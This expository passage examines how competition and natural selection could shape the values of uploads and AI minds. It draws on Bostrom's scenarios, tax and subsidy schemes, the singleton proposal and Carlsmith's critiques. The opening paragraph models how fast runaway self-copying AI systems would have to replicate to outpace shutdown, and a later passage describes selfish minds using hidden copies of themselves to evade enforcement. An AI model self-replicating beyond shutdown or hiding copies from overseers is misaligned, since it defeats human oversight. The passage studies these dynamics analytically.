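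To start such a population, a runaway system must leave more than one copy of itself, on average, before somebody shuts it down. Suppose each system tries to copy itself four times. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, a system leaves 0.8 copies on average, and 1,000 systems dwindle to about 107 after ten generations. At 30%, it leaves 1.2 copies, and 1,000 systems grow to about 6,200 over the same period.

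A laboratory test of copying skill would therefore measure only part of what matters, because their spread also depends on how quickly people find the copies and whether the copies can pay for hardware. Even a growing population wouldn't become more selfish if all its members stayed identical. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without mutating.

The domestication argument applies much less well to uploads. An upload that owns its hardware and decides whether to copy itself has never been domesticated. Putting it under a breeder's control would take away a person's control over their own reproduction.

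Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent minds would plan their own evolution, so natural selection would matter less as intelligence increased. But each mind can plan its own future without anyone planning the future of the whole population. In Hanson's example, the contract lawyers may all think carefully about whether to copy themselves, but copies of the few who agree to it still fill the profession.

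### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom describes two ways in which such a process could remove what people value, even while minds become more complex and productive.

In the first, uploads gradually outsource their thinking. An upload hires an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to manage its life. Modules that follow common standards work together better, so the market favours them. More efficient rivals displace uploads that insist on thinking for themselves. The result could be a rich, technologically advanced society with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

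In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Humour, friendship, art and play disappear because they take time that a competitor would use to produce more.

Bostrom uses the word "eudaemonic" for agents that keep consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake. A selfish mind that loves music can be eudaemonic, and not every altruist is, since an altruist can work without rest. Like the altruist in the base case, eudaemonic agents lose ground because they spend resources on something other than growth.

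Human history gives limited reassurance that altruists would survive such competition. Bostrom points out that humans don't try to have as many descendants as possible, or far more of them would donate to sperm banks. Their preferences evolved under earlier conditions and haven't adapted to modern ones. Some human generosity may also be left over from those earlier conditions.

Generosity might also survive as a display. A rich mind could give lavishly to show potential partners its wealth. Bostrom doubts that such signals would last, because an auditor could inspect a digital mind and confirm its wealth or skills for much less. Lavish giving would then no longer be useful as a signal, but an altruist might still attract partners by letting the auditor confirm its motives.

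### Changing what competition rewards

If competition leads to one of these futures, Bostrom sees only two solutions. One is to prevent minds that maximise their own growth from arising. He rejects this as the main strategy because he doubts anyone could foresee every route by which such minds might arise, and blocking all of those routes might require a static society that banned experiments. Prevention would also fail if some of the first uploads already had these preferences.

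The other solution is to change which traits help a mind grow. A ban on outsourcing would do this crudely. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies, which let people keep outsourcing where it is most productive. Not every niche has to favour eudaemonic agents, since robots without feelings could be useful if they added more resources than they took.

People who value altruists could instead pay voluntarily to preserve them, but everyone who wants altruists in the world benefits whether or not they contribute. Suppose a gift of 1 unit creates benefits worth 3 units, spread evenly over a million minds. A selfish mind would get back only 0.000003 units, so it keeps its money. An impartial altruist counts all 3 units and gives, so voluntary funding shrinks the resource share of the minds it is meant to protect.

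### A tax that makes giving neutral

In the base case, altruists and egoists both earn 10% a period, and altruists give away a fifth of that. A government could require every mind to give up a fifth of its returns, either as gifts to approved recipients or as tax. Altruists would satisfy the rule with the gifts they already make, egoists would pay the tax, and both groups' resources would grow by 8% a period.

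A subsidy can achieve the same balance. The government refunds the altruists' gifts and pays for this with an equal levy on everyone's resources. If altruists hold half of all resources, their gifts use up 1% of the total each period, so the levy is 1%. Growth is then

altruists: 10 − 2 + 2 − 1 = 9%
selfish minds: 10 − 1 = 9%.

If altruists hold a share x of resources, the levy is 2x percentage points and everyone's resources grow by 10 − 2x percent. The subsidy spreads the burden of giving over the whole population, so giving no longer reduces the altruists' share.

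Ability complicates the choice of tax rate.

| Selfish mind's return | Growth without tax | Growth with a 20% tax | Tax needed to limit growth to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 20% |
| 15% | 15% | 12% | 47% |

A 20% tax removes the disadvantage of giving but not of being less able. An altruist that also earns 15% and gives away a fifth grows by 12%, the same as the taxed egoist. An altruist that earns only 10% still falls behind. A 47% tax on the more capable egoist would protect that altruist too, but it would remove much of the reward for becoming more productive.

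Both schemes reward acts rather than motives. A selfish mind could meet the giving requirement by making gifts instead of paying tax, and its accounts would look the same as an altruist's. It might also "give" to a hidden copy of itself and claim a refund. The government would have to check that each gift reached someone outside the giver's control and didn't come back.

Neutrality stops giving from slowing the altruists' growth, but only up to a fifth of their returns, and it doesn't make altruism spread. A mind that gave away more than a fifth would still grow more slowly than minds that gave less, unless the government raised the required share or refunded the extra gifts.

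### Why the enforcer can have no rivals

The tax can fail even if only a tiny share of resources escapes it. Suppose selfish minds with one millionth of all resources avoid the tax and grow by 10% per period while everyone else grows by 8%. They would own half of all resources after about 750 periods, or roughly two years if minds double their resources every week. The enforcer therefore has to find every lineage's income, including what the lineage's copies earn elsewhere.

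Competition between regions creates the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose two regions start with equal resources. The first has the refund scheme and grows by 9% per period, and altruists own half its resources. The second contains only egoists and grows by 10%. Altruists keep their half of the first region indefinitely, but that region's share of the world's resources falls from half to 1% in about 500 periods.

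Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control this evolutionary process in the long run. A local government that favours eudaemonic agents at the expense of productivity loses to governments that don't, and it may drop the policy in advance because it expects to lose. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can reward something other than growth, as long as no group inside it becomes strong enough to overturn its rules.

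Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine or even a widely shared moral code that enforces itself, so it need not be a dictatorship. It could leave most of life alone and intervene only when something threatened its basic rules. To keep distant colonies within those rules, it could give all settlers a fundamental desire to obey them and to pass that desire on, and it could delay large-scale settlement until it knew how to do this.

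A singleton might also emerge from conflict. Bostrom expects that in a war over resources, eudaemonic agents and others would form mixed coalitions, which would bargain for members. If minds could verifiably and permanently commit to a coalition, some eudaemonic agents could join the eventual winners early and secure lasting protection. War would be a wasteful and risky way to reach an agreement that everyone could have made earlier.

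### The dangers of that much control

Bostrom warns that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Carlsmith develops this worry, arguing that people who favour central control tend to imagine the version they like best, but may get totalitarian rule or a world that stops learning and exploring. Established powers could behave like guilds and monopolies, which do worse work while keeping newcomers out. A rule against minds that grow too fast could become an excuse to destroy any group that might one day challenge the government.

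Carlsmith also questions whether anyone could exert this much control. Competition happens at many levels, between minds, firms, ideas and parts of the government. Stopping harmful selection at all of them would take extraordinary foresight, and the government's own values could drift in the meantime.

How much risk is worth taking to create a singleton depends partly on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Suppose competition would preserve 20% of the value of the best possible future and a well-run singleton would preserve 90%. If a badly run singleton would preserve nothing, trying to create one is worthwhile when the chance of getting a well-run one is above 22%. If a badly run singleton would have negative value, say minus 50%, that chance has to be above 50%. Nobody knows these numbers, but the second case shows why someone can fear competition and still oppose a world government.

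The competitive world might also be less empty than Bostrom fears. Carlsmith thinks consciousness could be part of any intelligent mind that models itself, in which case even locusts might have it. They would still need to solve problems and might find cooperation useful. He is less hopeful about kindness to the weak, the part of altruism that competition is least likely to preserve. In a Q&A after his talk, he agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values needed restraining.

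### When competition keeps values cooperative

Competition may have produced some human values. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, but groups need ways to keep members from cheating, such as friendship, anger at cheats and a sense of fairness. Artificial minds under the same pressures might develop similar values without a singleton.

Competition could also preserve variety. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Plankton compete fiercely in fairly uniform water, yet no single species has displaced all the rest. Carlsmith also suggests that there may be no single ranking of competitors by power, because a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

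Cooperative values can last, though, only if minds gain from working together, remember how others behaved and can punish cheats. They also require that no mind be stronger than all the others combined. The strongest mind may still have to respect a coalition of the rest if it has 40% of all power, but may not have to if it has 60%.

Cooperative values also depend on calculation taking a lot of computing. Suppose cheating is worthwhile in one deal out of 50 and gains 20 units of computing, or 0.4 units per deal on average. If checking each deal uses 1 unit, a mind does better to follow a simple rule of never cheating. If checking uses only 0.1 units, the mind that calculates does better. A conscience can therefore be an efficient shortcut, but a more capable rival may not need one.

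This mechanism protects the weak only by accident. A coalition restrains its strongest member because the other members have power, and animals have no power to contribute. Minds that cooperate closely might also merge into larger ones. The merged mind's values would then reflect what each mind could demand before joining, which would again exclude anyone with nothing to offer.

### If minds could fix their goals for good

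Selection can change a population's values only if some values help their holders grow. An altruist that could fix its goals permanently could postpone giving without risking that its values would change in the meantime. If all minds could fix their goals equally well, their values would no longer affect how well they competed, and the initial mix of values would largely determine the final one.

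The main objection is that keeping goals fixed takes resources. An altruist must check that each new version of itself still cares about others, and may have to reject powerful designs it can't verify. A mind that accepts any powerful successor can skip these checks.

Suppose careful checking lowers growth from 10% to 9% but prevents all drift, while unchecked lineages lose their original goal in 2% of their resources each period. The resources devoted to a particular goal then grow by 9% with checks and by

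1.10 × 0.98 − 1 = 7.8%

without them. An altruist should therefore check. But a mind that counts every successor as a success loses nothing through drift and grows by the full 10%. Against such a rival, the careful altruist falls from half of all resources to 1% in about 500 periods. This pressure would favour minds that care less about what their successors value.

The gap depends on how narrowly the altruist defines success. If it insists that successors share its exact moral views, it has to reject many designs. It can experiment more freely if it accepts any successor that cares about others, though it still has to confirm that the care is real.

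Permanently fixed goals would also preserve the altruist's mistakes. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which a mind gives a trusted copy or ally a limited time to reverse a change. The mind could then learn and improve, while someone who shared its earlier values checked whether its earlier self would have approved of the change. The overseer would have to understand the changed mind, which is harder if the change made it much more intelligent.
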